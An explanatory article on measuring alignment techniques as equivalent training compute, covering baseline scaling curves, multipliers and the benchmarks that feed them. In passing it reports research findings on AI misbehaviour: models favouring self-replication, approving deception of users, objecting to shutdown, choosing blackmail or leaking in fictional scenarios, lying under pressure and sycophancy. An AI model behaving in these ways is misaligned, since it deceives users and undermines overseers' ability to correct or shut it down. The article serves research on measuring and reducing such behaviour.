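# Expressing the Gains of Alignment Techniques as Equivalent Training Compute

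## What a compute equivalent is and where the idea comes from

A compute equivalent expresses the effect of a training technique as the amount of ordinary training compute that would have produced the same result without it. Researchers who follow AI capabilities have used compute equivalents since at least 2020 to measure progress in algorithms. More recently, a few have applied them to alignment techniques, which are methods that make an AI system behave as its developers intend or keep it from acquiring dangerous abilities. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, for example, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical words and phrases from a language model's training text. They report a 7,000-fold "compute slowdown" on medicine, meaning that their largest filtered model predicts medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of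 the compute.

### Compute, loss and the baseline curve

Developers build a language model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Post-training is everything after that, including training on examples of good answers, training on human ratings, and most safety training. Below, "compute" means the arithmetic operations used in pretraining, unless another stage is specified. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs).

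A simple estimate gives the compute of a training run:

C ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. For each token, the model uses every parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a small model of 64 million parameters on 1.2 billion tokens. By the formula, that run took about 4.6 × 10^17 FLOP. The paper doesn't state this figure, which is calculated from its parameter and token counts.

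The same compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Training is compute-optimal when the split between model size and text gives the best result for the budget. The usual rule, from DeepMind's 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla, is to increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. If the baseline model is trained with a poor split, it needs more compute than it should to match the technique, so the compute equivalent overstates the technique's gain.

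Most work in this area measures performance by loss, a number for how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better. Over a wide range, loss falls with compute along a power law:

L = αC^(−β)

Here α sets the general level of the loss, and β, the scaling exponent, sets how fast the loss falls as compute grows. If β = 0.05, for example, doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3.4%, and ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%. Researchers get the baseline curve for a technique by fitting this relation to models trained without it.

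A compute equivalent comes from reading the baseline curve backwards, from a loss to the compute that would produce it. Suppose a technique lowers the loss by 10% at no extra compute. An ordinary model would need about 8.2 times the compute to match that if β = 0.05, but only about 2.9 times if β = 0.1. A given improvement is worth more compute when the curve is flatter, so a large compute figure can reflect a small change in score. Shilov and colleagues convert to compute because loss is also hard to interpret on its own. They point out that going from a loss of 10 to 9, where a model is close to guessing, takes far less data and compute than going from 3 to 2.

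### Algorithmic progress as compute saved

The method comes from research on capabilities. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) set out to measure how much the algorithms for training image classifiers had improved. Accuracy was a poor measure, since a rise from 94.99% to 99.99% is a much greater achievement than a rise from 89% to 94%. They instead treated neural networks the way computer scientists treat classic problems such as sorting, holding the task fixed and comparing how much computation it takes.

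"Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks" uses the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern interest in deep learning, as its fixed task. AlexNet reached 79.1% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, meaning that the right label was among its five best guesses for 79.1% of images. The paper measures how much compute later architectures, mostly in public re-implementations, needed to match AlexNet. It calculates this compute by multiplying the operations per image, the images per pass through the data, and the number of passes. By 2019 the best architecture, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which corresponds to a halving every 16 months. It needed 22 times fewer passes, and each pass took about half as much compute.

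The figure of 44 is sensitive to the accuracy target and the training recipe, as Hernandez and Brown acknowledge. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its makers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30. Reducing the target by 0.3 percentage points thus lowers the result by about a third. The training recipe mattered even more, as a smoother schedule for the learning rate (the size of each correction to the parameters) often raised the measured efficiency of the newer models by a factor of two to four.

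Retraining every historical system is rarely practical for language models, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, relied mainly on published results. They collected results for more than 400 models on three standard collections of text, of which about 231 models, spanning 2012 to 2023, were usable. They fitted a scaling law with separate terms for parameters and data, assuming that each later year of publication multiplies the "effective" parameters and the "effective" data by a constant factor. A newer model then behaves as if it had more parameters and training data than it does. From the fitted factors, they estimated that algorithmic progress takes about eight months to match the effect of doubling compute, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

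At that rate, the gain from 2014 to 2023 would be around 22,000 times. Ho and colleagues call this a naive extrapolation and note that they do not directly observe a gain of that size in their data. Their estimate for a single innovation is closer to what an alignment researcher would want. The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, typically lowered the loss by 4.6%. That is equivalent to multiplying compute by 7.2, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. The change in loss is modest and the interval is very wide because loss falls slowly as compute grows.

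The two studies obtain their baselines differently, and the same difference arises in alignment. Hernandez and Brown ran the old and new systems themselves, while Ho and colleagues relied on models that other people had built for other purposes. Across those models, algorithms improved as budgets grew, so the two effects are hard to separate. Both studies also report one rate for a whole period, whereas Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, allow the gain to change with the amount of compute.

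### From compute-equivalent gain to alignment

The quantity is known as the compute-equivalent gain. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) defines it as C′/C, where C is the training compute of the model with the technique and C′ is the training compute a model without it would need to perform as well. If a model with the technique matches one without it that had five times the training compute, the gain is 5. The paper introduced the measure as a "common currency" for improvements, such as web browsing and better prompts, that researchers had tested on unrelated benchmarks.

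Nothing in the definition restricts it to capabilities. For an alignment technique, the benchmark becomes a safety outcome, the measured quantity that the technique is meant to improve, such as the rate of harmful answers. The baseline curve relates that outcome to compute for models trained without the technique. The point where the curve reaches the score of the treated model is the equivalent compute, and dividing it by the compute actually spent gives the compute multiplier:

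M = equivalent compute ÷ compute actually spent

A multiplier above 1 is a gain and one below 1 is a loss. Whether a loss is bad depends on the outcome being measured. Alignment research uses the multiplier for three purposes.

One use of a compute equivalent is to express how much a technique improves a safety outcome. If a model trained with the technique gives harmful answers as rarely as an ordinary model trained with five times the compute, M is 5. This is the original compute-equivalent gain applied to a different measure of success.

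A compute equivalent can also express how much a technique slows a model's learning of unwanted knowledge. In these cases researchers want the model to be bad at something, such as the biology behind a weapon, so a good technique has a multiplier far below 1. They usually report the inverse as a slowdown. Rathi and Radford do this for medicine, which stands in for more dangerous subjects in their experiments.

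The multiplier can also measure damage to abilities that a model should keep. Removing one body of knowledge tends to damage others, and the compute penalty, 1 minus M as a percentage, measures that damage. Shilov and colleagues confined biology to a small set of parameters during training and then deleted those parameters. The resulting model did as well on general knowledge as an ordinary model trained with 5% less compute. The penalty on biology, the knowledge they meant to remove, was 99%.

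Papers express compute equivalents in different forms, so the table shows the same quantity in each form. One entry in each row comes from a source, and the others are calculated from it.

| Multiplier M | As a gain or slowdown | As a compute penalty | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5-fold gain | not used | Toy example in Davidson and colleagues |
| 0.95 | 1.05-fold slowdown | 5% | General knowledge, Shilov and colleagues |
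| 0.01 | 100-fold slowdown | 99% | Biology, Shilov and colleagues |
| 1/7,000 | 7,000-fold slowdown | 99.99% | Medicine, Rathi and Radford |

Percentages work well for small losses but badly for large ones. Losses of 99% and 99.99% differ by a factor of 70 in compute, which a reader could easily miss.

### Reasons to want the figure

Alignment papers report their results in many units. One team may halve the rate of harmful answers, while another adds six points on a test of truthfulness, and there is no obvious way to compare the two. Measuring both against the same series of ordinary models converts them to training compute, which makes them roughly comparable. Davidson and colleagues warn that a compute-equivalent gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make an enhancement as useful overall as five times the training compute, since extra compute tends to improve a model across the board and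 an enhancement often helps in only one domain. The warning applies at least as much to a technique that reduces one kind of bad behaviour.

The unit also allows a technique's benefits to be compared with its alignment tax, which is any performance an aligned system loses, or extra money or time it requires, relative to an unaligned one. For example, a developer can express both a fivefold gain on a safety outcome and a 5% penalty on general knowledge in terms of training compute. The two numbers still concern different outcomes, so the developer cannot simply subtract one from the other to determine whether the trade is a good one. Someone has to decide how much the safety outcome matters.

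Perhaps the best reason to use a compute equivalent is that it lets readers compare a technique with ordinary scaling, since some safety outcomes improve as developers build larger models. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the compute budgets of notable models have grown about 4.1-fold a year. That rate implies that a technique equivalent to multiplying compute by four (M = 4) achieves about as much as one year of scaling, and a technique with M = 1.2 achieves as much as less than two months of it. Where larger models do worse on an outcome, no amount of extra compute would reproduce the technique's gain, so it has no compute equivalent.

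### How far the practice has spread

Few safety papers from 2025 and 2026 explicitly use compute equivalents. The clear cases are the two already named, by Shilov and colleagues in December 2025 and by Rathi and Radford a few weeks later. Both have authors at Anthropic and are about removing knowledge during pretraining. Rathi and Radford credit the earlier paper for their method of calculating the ratio. They also credit *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025), in which Held, Hall and colleagues trained 255 models to track how performance gaps between kinds of text change with compute. That paper is about scaling in general, not a safety technique.

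Other safety papers use older units. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as the drop in a model's score on a general evaluation after safety training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which adds synthetic text about AI behaviour to the training data, defines the tax as implementation difficulty and lost general capability. *DETER* (2026), a method for suppressing knowledge during pretraining, builds on the same line of work as the two compute-equivalent papers but reports general and medical loss relative to a model trained without filtering.

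In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) proposes that researchers could state the capability lost to alignment "as the training compute the drop is worth", which is the same quantity as the compute penalty. He instead measures the effort needed to bring a model up to a fixed safety target. Compute spent on alignment is a different quantity from compute equivalent to its effect, though both are measured in FLOP.

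The two measured cases report slowdowns and penalties. Neither gives a multiplier above 1 for a safety outcome, which is what the phrase "gain of an alignment technique" most naturally suggests. The closest example comes from an older survey of capabilities, in which Davidson and colleagues put the compute multiplier for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early model trained on human preferences, at more than 3,900 on following instructions. For most other alignment techniques, anyone who wants a compute equivalent has to derive it from published scores at several model sizes.

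## Choosing a safety outcome that compute can improve

A technique has a compute multiplier only if models trained without it get better at the chosen outcome as their training compute grows. Otherwise, they may never match the score of a model trained with the technique. Researchers therefore need to know how the outcome changes with scale before they express a technique's effect as compute.

### When extra compute helps, does nothing or hurts

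Suppose a model trained with an alignment technique and 10^21 FLOP gives harmful answers to 10% of test prompts, while an ordinary model trained with the same compute does so for 20%. How much compute this halving is equivalent to depends on how ordinary models do at other budgets. The table gives three invented sets of results for ordinary models.

| Effect of scale | Ordinary, 10^20 FLOP | Ordinary, 10^21 | Ordinary, 10^22 | With technique, 10^21 | Multiplier M |
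|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | 40% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| Does nothing | 20% | 20% | 20% | 10% | Undefined |
| Hurts | 10% | 20% | 40% | 10% | None: no larger model matches |

If scale helps, an ordinary model matches the technique at 10^22 FLOP, so the multiplier M is 10. A team reporting this result should also give the two harm rates and the range of compute over which it tested ordinary models.

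If scale does not change the rate, M is undefined. Calling it infinite would give a technique that lowered the rate from 20% to 19.9% the same multiplier as one that lowered it to 10%. It is better to report the drop at equal compute, from 20% to 10%, and add that ordinary models showed no trend between 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP.

Nearly flat curves cause more trouble than flat ones because they still give a finite compute equivalent. If each tenfold increase in compute cut the rate by only a twentieth, such as from 20% to 19%, an ordinary model would need about 30 trillion times the compute to get from 20% to 10%. That figure reflects the flatness of the curve far more than the quality of the technique. Treating the curve as flat is safer when the uncertainty range for the slope includes zero.

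If the outcome gets worse with scale, no amount of extra compute matches the technique, but the formula still gives a misleading value for M. The curve passes through 10% at 10^20 FLOP, so M is 0.1, which would normally mean that the technique had wasted 90% of the compute. The team should leave M out, report the drop at equal compute, and say that the outcome gets worse with scale. A technique that works here may be more valuable than one with a large M, since scaling alone would make the problem worse.

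The published slowdowns for biology and medicine avoid these difficulties, because ordinary models reliably learn more of both subjects as compute grows. Harmful behaviour changes less reliably with compute. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) collected 38,961 attempts by 324 crowdworkers to get harmful statements out of Anthropic's models. Plain language models of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters were about equally easy to attack. Models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that a second model predicts people will rate highly, became harder to attack as they grew. Since enlarging the plain models did not make them harder to attack, the gain from RLHF has no compute equivalent on this outcome, although three model sizes are limited evidence that the trend is flat.

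### Risky tendencies in ordinary pretraining

The 255 models trained by Held and colleagues are the best available check on how safety outcomes change during pretraining alone. The team trained 85 models on each of three text datasets (CommonPile, DCLM Baseline and Nemotron), with compute budgets from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. They tried several model sizes at each budget so that they could compare compute-optimal models.

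Their main tool is the ratio between two errors. If both errors follow power laws in compute, then so does the ratio:

G(F) = γF^(Δβ)

Here F is compute, G is the ratio, γ sets the ratio's starting level, and Δβ is the difference between the two scaling exponents. When Δβ is zero, both errors fall by the same proportion as compute grows, so the ratio stays constant. When Δβ is 0.02, the ratio grows by about 10% for every hundredfold increase in compute, because the error in the numerator falls more slowly than the error in the denominator.

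Scale narrowed the gaps between academic subjects on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but widened some gaps between regional varieties of English and narrowed others. These regional gaps changed with model size when the training data was fixed at 10 billion tokens, but stayed almost the same when a model of fixed size was trained on more text. A baseline made by training for longer might therefore give a different multiplier from one made by enlarging the model.

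For AI risk, Held and colleagues used Anthropic's 154 sets of test questions about undesirable tendencies, which a language model had written. They grouped the tendencies into five clusters and measured the probability each model gave to the risky answers. Answers expressing a desire for self-improvement, influence or self-replication became more likely as compute grew. Answers in the "scheming" cluster, such as approving of deceiving users for their own good, stayed roughly flat. "Incorrigibility", which includes objecting to being shut down, stayed roughly flat on one of the three collections and declined on the other two.

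Most of these outcomes would therefore give no multiplier, and incorrigibility would give an unstable one. On Nemotron, incorrigibility fell by 0.39 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, so a technique that lowered it by one point would be worth about 370 times the compute. The same improvement would be worth about 2,800 times the compute on DCLM, where the slope was 0.29 points, and about 10^33 times on CommonPile, where it was 0.03. Held and colleagues publish the slopes but not these multipliers. Dividing one point by the slope gives the number of tenfold increases in each multiplier. The models are also very small by current standards, and the probability of a risky answer on a questionnaire is only loosely connected to what a model would do.

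An appendix to the paper applies the same ratio to training methods. Held and colleagues trained models with several optimisers, the algorithms that correct a model's parameters, and plotted each one's loss relative to that of AdamW, a standard optimiser. The ordinary loss curves were hard to tell apart. The relative curves showed that the Muon optimiser's clear advantage at small scales shrank as compute increased, while methods designed for stable training became more useful. An alignment researcher could plot a technique against its baseline in the same way. The ratio can be calculated from just two scores at equal compute, even when M cannot be calculated. It is 0.5 in all three invented cases above.

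### Safety benchmarks that track capability

Before paying to train a series of models, researchers can check whether released models trained with more compute score better on a safety benchmark. Ren, Basart and colleagues did this for the main safety benchmarks of the time in *Safetywashing* (2024). They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and combined them into a single capability score, using the weights that best separated the models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the benchmark results. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score. For the 21 models whose training compute they could estimate, they did the same with compute.

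The table gives some of their rank correlations, with higher scores meaning safer models. The last column is an inference from the correlations and does not appear in the paper.

| Benchmark | What it measures | With capability | With compute | Prospect for a multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% | Good |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral norms | 82.2% | 81.6% | Good |
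| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% | 79.8% | Good |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% | Poor |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that evade safety training | −31.4% | −15.2% | Poor |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% | None |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5% | −91.1% | None as a gain, good as a slowdown |

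For comparison, the average correlation between capability benchmarks was 67.5%. About half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. Ren and colleagues warned of "safetywashing", in which developers present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

These correlations are useful for screening outcomes, but they can't replace a baseline curve. The chat models came from many developers and had already been through post-training, which often includes safety training. A rank correlation also shows the direction of a trend but not its slope, and M depends heavily on the slope.

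The choice of metric can matter as much as the choice of safety property. Calibration, for example, is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Across language models, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while the root mean square calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%. The Brier score adds a calibration term to a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, so a compute multiplier based on it would partly measure accuracy.

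Later work has supported the finding that knowledge and conduct scale differently. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) pressured models to make a false factual claim, then asked about the same fact neutrally, and counted a lie when the claim contradicted the neutral answer. Across 27 models, compute had a rank correlation of 87.3% with the accuracy of the neutral answers and −59.9% with honesty. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual reliability, found that larger models knew more but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

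The sign of such a correlation can depend on which models a researcher includes. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared a score for academic knowledge with several kinds of conduct. Among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, the more knowledgeable ones were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge and safe conduct. In a pool of 40 models, the correlation weakened to −0.16. An apparent trade-off between two of the paper's safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, disappeared across 18 models.

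### Whether a capability-like gain counts as alignment

Multipliers are therefore easiest to define for outcomes that improve with compute, as capabilities do, but these are also the outcomes where it is most doubtful that a gain comes from better alignment. If truthfulness rises with compute anyway, a technique that raises it may just be making the model more capable. *Safetywashing*, by Ren and colleagues, goes further and argues that safety researchers may do better to leave such problems to scaling and work on ones that will persist.

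One reply is that a gain at matched capability still counts. Suppose a technique has a compute multiplier of M = 3 on TruthfulQA. If it also has M = 3 on general knowledge and reasoning, it is a more efficient way to train models, and calling it an alignment technique adds little. If its multiplier on general ability is about 1, it has made the model more truthful without making it more capable overall, and that gain shouldn't be dismissed just because larger models are also more truthful. Publishing both multipliers lets readers see which case applies.

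Ren and colleagues accept part of this reply. They say the Brier score may isolate calibration when researchers compare techniques on a single model, but misleads when they compare different models. However, they doubt that researchers will keep holding the model constant once a benchmark becomes popular. In research on robustness to corrupted images, for instance, the first metrics controlled for capability, but later papers gradually stopped using them. That is a good reason to be wary of leaderboards, but it does not invalidate a properly controlled comparison.

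There is also some evidence that safety varies independently of capability. Wang and colleagues found that models with similar knowledge scores differed in safety, partly depending on which company made them. This suggests that training choices matter, although the study can't show which ones, and its knowledge score may not capture how well a model acts as an agent.

Models matched on general capability can still differ in narrow areas of knowledge. A technique could raise a model's TruthfulQA score by teaching it the facts behind common misconceptions, with almost no effect on its score on a broad exam. Measures like MASK, which compare a model's statements with its own answers to neutral prompts, largely avoid this problem. But scale improves results on these measures the least, so they rarely yield a compute multiplier.

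### Trends that reverse

TruthfulQA was once a standard example of inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse. When *TruthfulQA* (2021) introduced the benchmark, the largest model in one family was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller, apparently because larger models had learned popular falsehoods better. An alignment technique tested on the benchmark at that time would have had no compute multiplier. By 2024 the trend had reversed, as indicated by the strong positive correlation in *Safetywashing* between models' general capabilities and their TruthfulQA scores.

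Other examples followed the same pattern. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest that attracted 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11 tasks on which larger models did worse. In one task, models had to repeat a sentence exactly, including its spelling mistakes, but larger models tended to correct them. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested the 11 tasks on a Google model trained with about five times more compute than any in the contest. Performance still got steadily worse with scale on only four tasks, and including one worked example in the prompt removed the steady decline on those four.

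Inverse scaling has become less common but has not disappeared. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that models of up to 10 billion parameters beat models of at least 70 billion on 115 of 1,485 benchmark problems. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) re-examined 375 cases in which a smaller model that processes images and text had beaten a larger one. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the larger model's typical disadvantage disappeared, but the smaller model still won in about a quarter of the cases. A multiplier, or a statement that none exists, therefore holds only for the range of compute and the style of prompt tested.

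### Loss, failure rates and preference scores

Loss usually gives the smoothest baseline curve, but most safety questions concern behaviour. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 on which performance improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the rest, performance was noisy, stayed flat, jumped suddenly or got worse as loss fell. Some of these failures come from the experiment. For example, one task seemed to have no trend across models with too narrow a range of loss, but showed a clearer one across a wider range.

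Researchers sometimes use general pretraining loss as a stand-in for behaviour. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews evidence that models with equal pretraining loss have similar capabilities, even when their sizes and architectures differ, provided that their pretraining data is the same. Alignment techniques that change the pretraining data don't meet this condition. Loss on text chosen to suit the technique, such as medical writing for a technique that removes medical knowledge, is a better measure, but it still reflects the probability a model assigns to text rather than how the model behaves.

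Failure rates measure a model's behavior directly, but whether M exists can depend on which failures a researcher counts. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested how often models wrote code for requests that no one could fulfil. For requests that were impossible in theory, the failure rate fell from 0.84 among the smallest models to 0.32 among the largest. For requests involving a plausible but nonexistent item, such as an invented software package, the rate fell only from 0.88 to 0.61, and the trend was not statistically significant. Combining both kinds of request into one rate would hide this difference.

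Failure rates also have floors and ceilings, where a test can't separate models. Wang and colleagues found that 11 of 22 models refused every harmful request under one jailbreak prompt. If an ordinary model and a model with the technique both refuse everything, their scores can't show how much compute the technique is worth. Averaging over three prompts left no model with a perfect score. At the other extreme, small models may do no better than guessing on a multiple-choice test. Held and colleagues detected progress in smaller models by scoring the probability of the full answer instead of its letter.

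Some scoring rules count incompetence as safety. AgentHarm, a test of whether models will carry out harmful tasks, gives a safe score to a model that tries and fails. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest of the 18 models tested, got the safest score. On such a test, larger models may appear less safe only because they are more competent.

Preference scores measure which answers people prefer, or which ones models trained to imitate their judgements rate higher. These scores tend to rise with compute, so they can usually be used to calculate a compute multiplier. But people also prefer more capable answers, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a safer model. Scores for harmlessness alone can reward evasive answers. In the study by Ganguli and colleagues, the systems that were hardest to attack at every model size picked the least harmful of 16 candidate answers, and they tended to stay harmless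 by being evasive.

Many rates and preference scores now come from a language model acting as judge, and its mistakes create false floors and ceilings. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the expected score as

measured score = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

where θ is the true share of acceptable answers, q₁ is the chance that the judge recognises an acceptable answer, and q₀ is the chance that it recognises an unacceptable one. With q₀ = 0.7 and q₁ = 0.9, a model with no acceptable answers scores 30% and a perfect model scores 90%.

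If the judge makes the same errors on every model, these distortions largely cancel out of M, because they shift the baseline curve and the technique's score together, but the narrower range of scores makes random noise more damaging. M becomes seriously biased when the technique changes how often the judge is wrong. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that small changes, such as to the style of an answer, could increase the share of harmful answers missed by a safety judge by as much as 0.24.

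An error of that size can give a multiplier above 1 to a technique that prevents no harm. In the invented case where scale helps, suppose the judge misses 10% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. The reported harm rate for the ordinary model at 10^21 FLOP would then be 22%. Now suppose a technique leaves the true rate at 20% but changes the style of the answers, so that the judge misses 34% of the harmful ones. The reported rate falls to about 17%, which an ordinary model would reach with three times the compute, so the technique gets M = 3 even though the true rate hasn't changed.

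Lee and colleagues correct for judge error by estimating q₀ and q₁ from answers that people have also labelled. In one of their examples, about 200 labelled answers are enough for a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cautions against assuming that one correction fits every model in a comparison. For a compute equivalent, it is safer to have people label separate samples from the ordinary models and from the model trained with the technique.

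## Fitting the baseline curve and reading off the multiplier

When ordinary models get better at a safety outcome as compute grows, researchers can work out a technique's compute multiplier in six steps:

1. Train or collect a ladder of baseline models, which are ordinary models spanning a range of compute.
2. Fit a curve to their scores.
3. Train a model with the technique and measure it on the same test.
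4. Invert the curve to find the compute at which an ordinary model would reach that score.
5. Divide this equivalent compute by the compute actually spent.
6. Attach an interval that allows for noise in the scores and doubt about the curve.

The published slowdowns for removing biology and medicine come from the same steps, with loss as the score.

### From the curve to a multiplier

The power law L = αC^(−β) becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic:

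log L = log α − β log C

A straight-line fit to the ladder therefore gives both constants. Solving for compute at the treated model's score L gives the equivalent compute, and dividing by the compute C spent on that model gives the multiplier:

C_eq = (α/L)^(1/β)

M = C_eq/C

If the curve gives an ordinary model with compute C a score of L₀, then α cancels out:

M = (L₀/L)^(1/β)

In an invented example, ordinary models fail on 20% of safety prompts at 10^21 FLOP and on 16% at 10^22 FLOP, so β = log₁₀(20/16), or about 0.097. A technique halves the failure rate at 10^21 FLOP to 10%, so M = 2^(1/0.097), or about 1,300.

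The equivalent compute is then 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 130 times the budget of the largest baseline model. The ladder shows only that an ordinary model needs more than 10^22 FLOP to reach 10%, so M is above 10. The estimate of 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the last measurement.

### Shallow curves and long extrapolations

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) gives 2^(1/β) as the factor by which a resource must grow to halve an error. Halving the error therefore takes four times the compute at β = 0.5, 32 times at β = 0.2, about 1,000 times at β = 0.1 and about a million times at β = 0.05. Small reductions in error can also correspond to large increases in compute. In the invented example, lowering the failure rate from 20% to 19% would be equivalent to using 1.7 times the compute.

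A shallow curve also magnifies measurement error. When β is about 0.1, a 1% relative error in the treated model's score changes M by about 10%. If the measured rate were 9% instead of 10%, M would be about 3,800, and at 11% it would be about 480. With 1,000 test prompts, the standard error of a 10% failure rate is about 0.95 percentage points, so sampling error alone could easily produce either result. The 95% interval for M would run from about 220 to 11,000. Narrowing it to a factor of two in each direction would take about 7,700 prompts, even if the baseline curve were known perfectly.

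The table compares this technique with a weaker one, also invented, that reaches 17% and so has an equivalent compute inside the ladder.

| | Technique reaches 10% | Technique reaches 17% |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent compute | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, far beyond the ladder | 5.3 × 10^21 FLOP, inside the ladder |
| M, best estimate | 1,300 | 5.3 |
| M if the technique's rate is one point lower | 3,800 | 10 |
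| M if the technique's rate is one point higher | 480 | 3.0 |
| M if the larger baseline model fails on 15%, not 16% | 260 | 3.7 |
| M if the larger baseline model fails on 17%, not 16% | 18,000 | 10 |

Varying one baseline score from one point lower to one point higher changes the extrapolated multiplier by a factor of about 70, but the interpolated multiplier by a factor of less than 3. Interpolation is more reliable because measured models on both sides constrain the curve.

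A team that expects a large multiplier can often avoid extrapolating by applying the technique to a smaller model and finding how little compute the treated model needs to match an ordinary one on the ladder. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain this way. Davidson and colleagues consider both definitions valid, without preferring either, but point out that the definitions give different numbers if the gain changes with scale.

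### Floors and ceilings

Some of a language model's loss never goes away, because no model can predict text perfectly. Fits to loss therefore usually include a constant E, the irreducible loss:

L = E + αC^(−β)

C_eq = (α/(L − E))^(1/β)

For the Chinchilla scaling law, Gundlach and colleagues derive C_eq = 5.4 × 10^19/(L − 1.69)^6.5. Lowering the loss from 3.0 to 2.9 therefore takes 1.7 times the compute, while lowering it from 2.0 to 1.9 takes almost 13 times. Near the floor of 1.69, even small improvements correspond to large multipliers. A loss at or below the floor has no equivalent compute.

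Failure rates can have floors too, for example if some of the test prompts are mislabelled. In the invented example, M is 1,300 with no floor, about 3,500 if models fail on 5% of all prompts however much compute they get, about 26,000 if that floor is 8%, and undefined if it is 10%. The curves for all of these floors pass exactly through the two baseline scores, so a ladder needs at least three budgets, and preferably more, to give any evidence of a floor.

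Even for ordinary pretraining loss, researchers disagree about the floor. Gundlach and colleagues list estimates from 1.68 to 2.01 on various text datasets, and use 1.9. Their results changed relatively little when they tried values from 1.6 to 2.2, probably because their small models' losses were still far above any of these floors.

Benchmark accuracy has a floor and a ceiling, so an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, usually fits better than a power law. The clearest published example is Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*. They trained five models and let each one look up passages from its own pretraining data while answering MMLU questions. For the models without this retrieval, they fitted accuracy y to compute C as

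y = 0.25 + 0.6907/(1 + exp[−0.7968 × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀(2.48 × 10^22))])

The floor of 0.25 is the score from guessing among four answers, and the ceiling of 0.9407 is an estimate of the best achievable accuracy. Solving for compute gives

log₁₀ C_eq = log₁₀(2.48 × 10^22) + (1/0.7968) × ln[(y − 0.25)/(0.9407 − y)]

On this curve, going from 58% to 60% takes 1.4 times the compute, but going from 90% to 92% takes 7.7 times. The table shows the published results, and its last column is calculated from them.

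| Training compute (FLOP) | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | Equivalent compute (FLOP) | Published M | M with both scores read off the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.64 × 10^21 | 48.7% | 60.6% | 2.98 × 10^22 | 5.28 | 7.8 |
| 1.90 × 10^22 | 60.2% | 69.4% | 1.36 × 10^23 | 7.17 | 4.9 |
| 7.04 × 10^22 | 66.2% | 74.1% | 3.34 × 10^23 | 4.74 | 4.3 |
| 1.74 × 10^23 | 71.1% | 77.8% | 7.35 × 10^23 | 4.23 | 4.0 |
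| 7.34 × 10^23 | 76.3% | 81.9% | 2.11 × 10^24 | 2.88 | 4.0 |

Fang and colleagues calculate the multiplier by dividing by the compute actually spent, the standard definition. This works well only if the ordinary models' scores lie close to the curve. Here the scores fall below it at both ends and above it in the middle. The model trained with 1.90 × 10^22 FLOP, for example, does as well as the curve predicts for 2.78 × 10^22 FLOP. The retrieval version uses the same model, so it shares that advantage, which inflates the published multiplier of 7.17.

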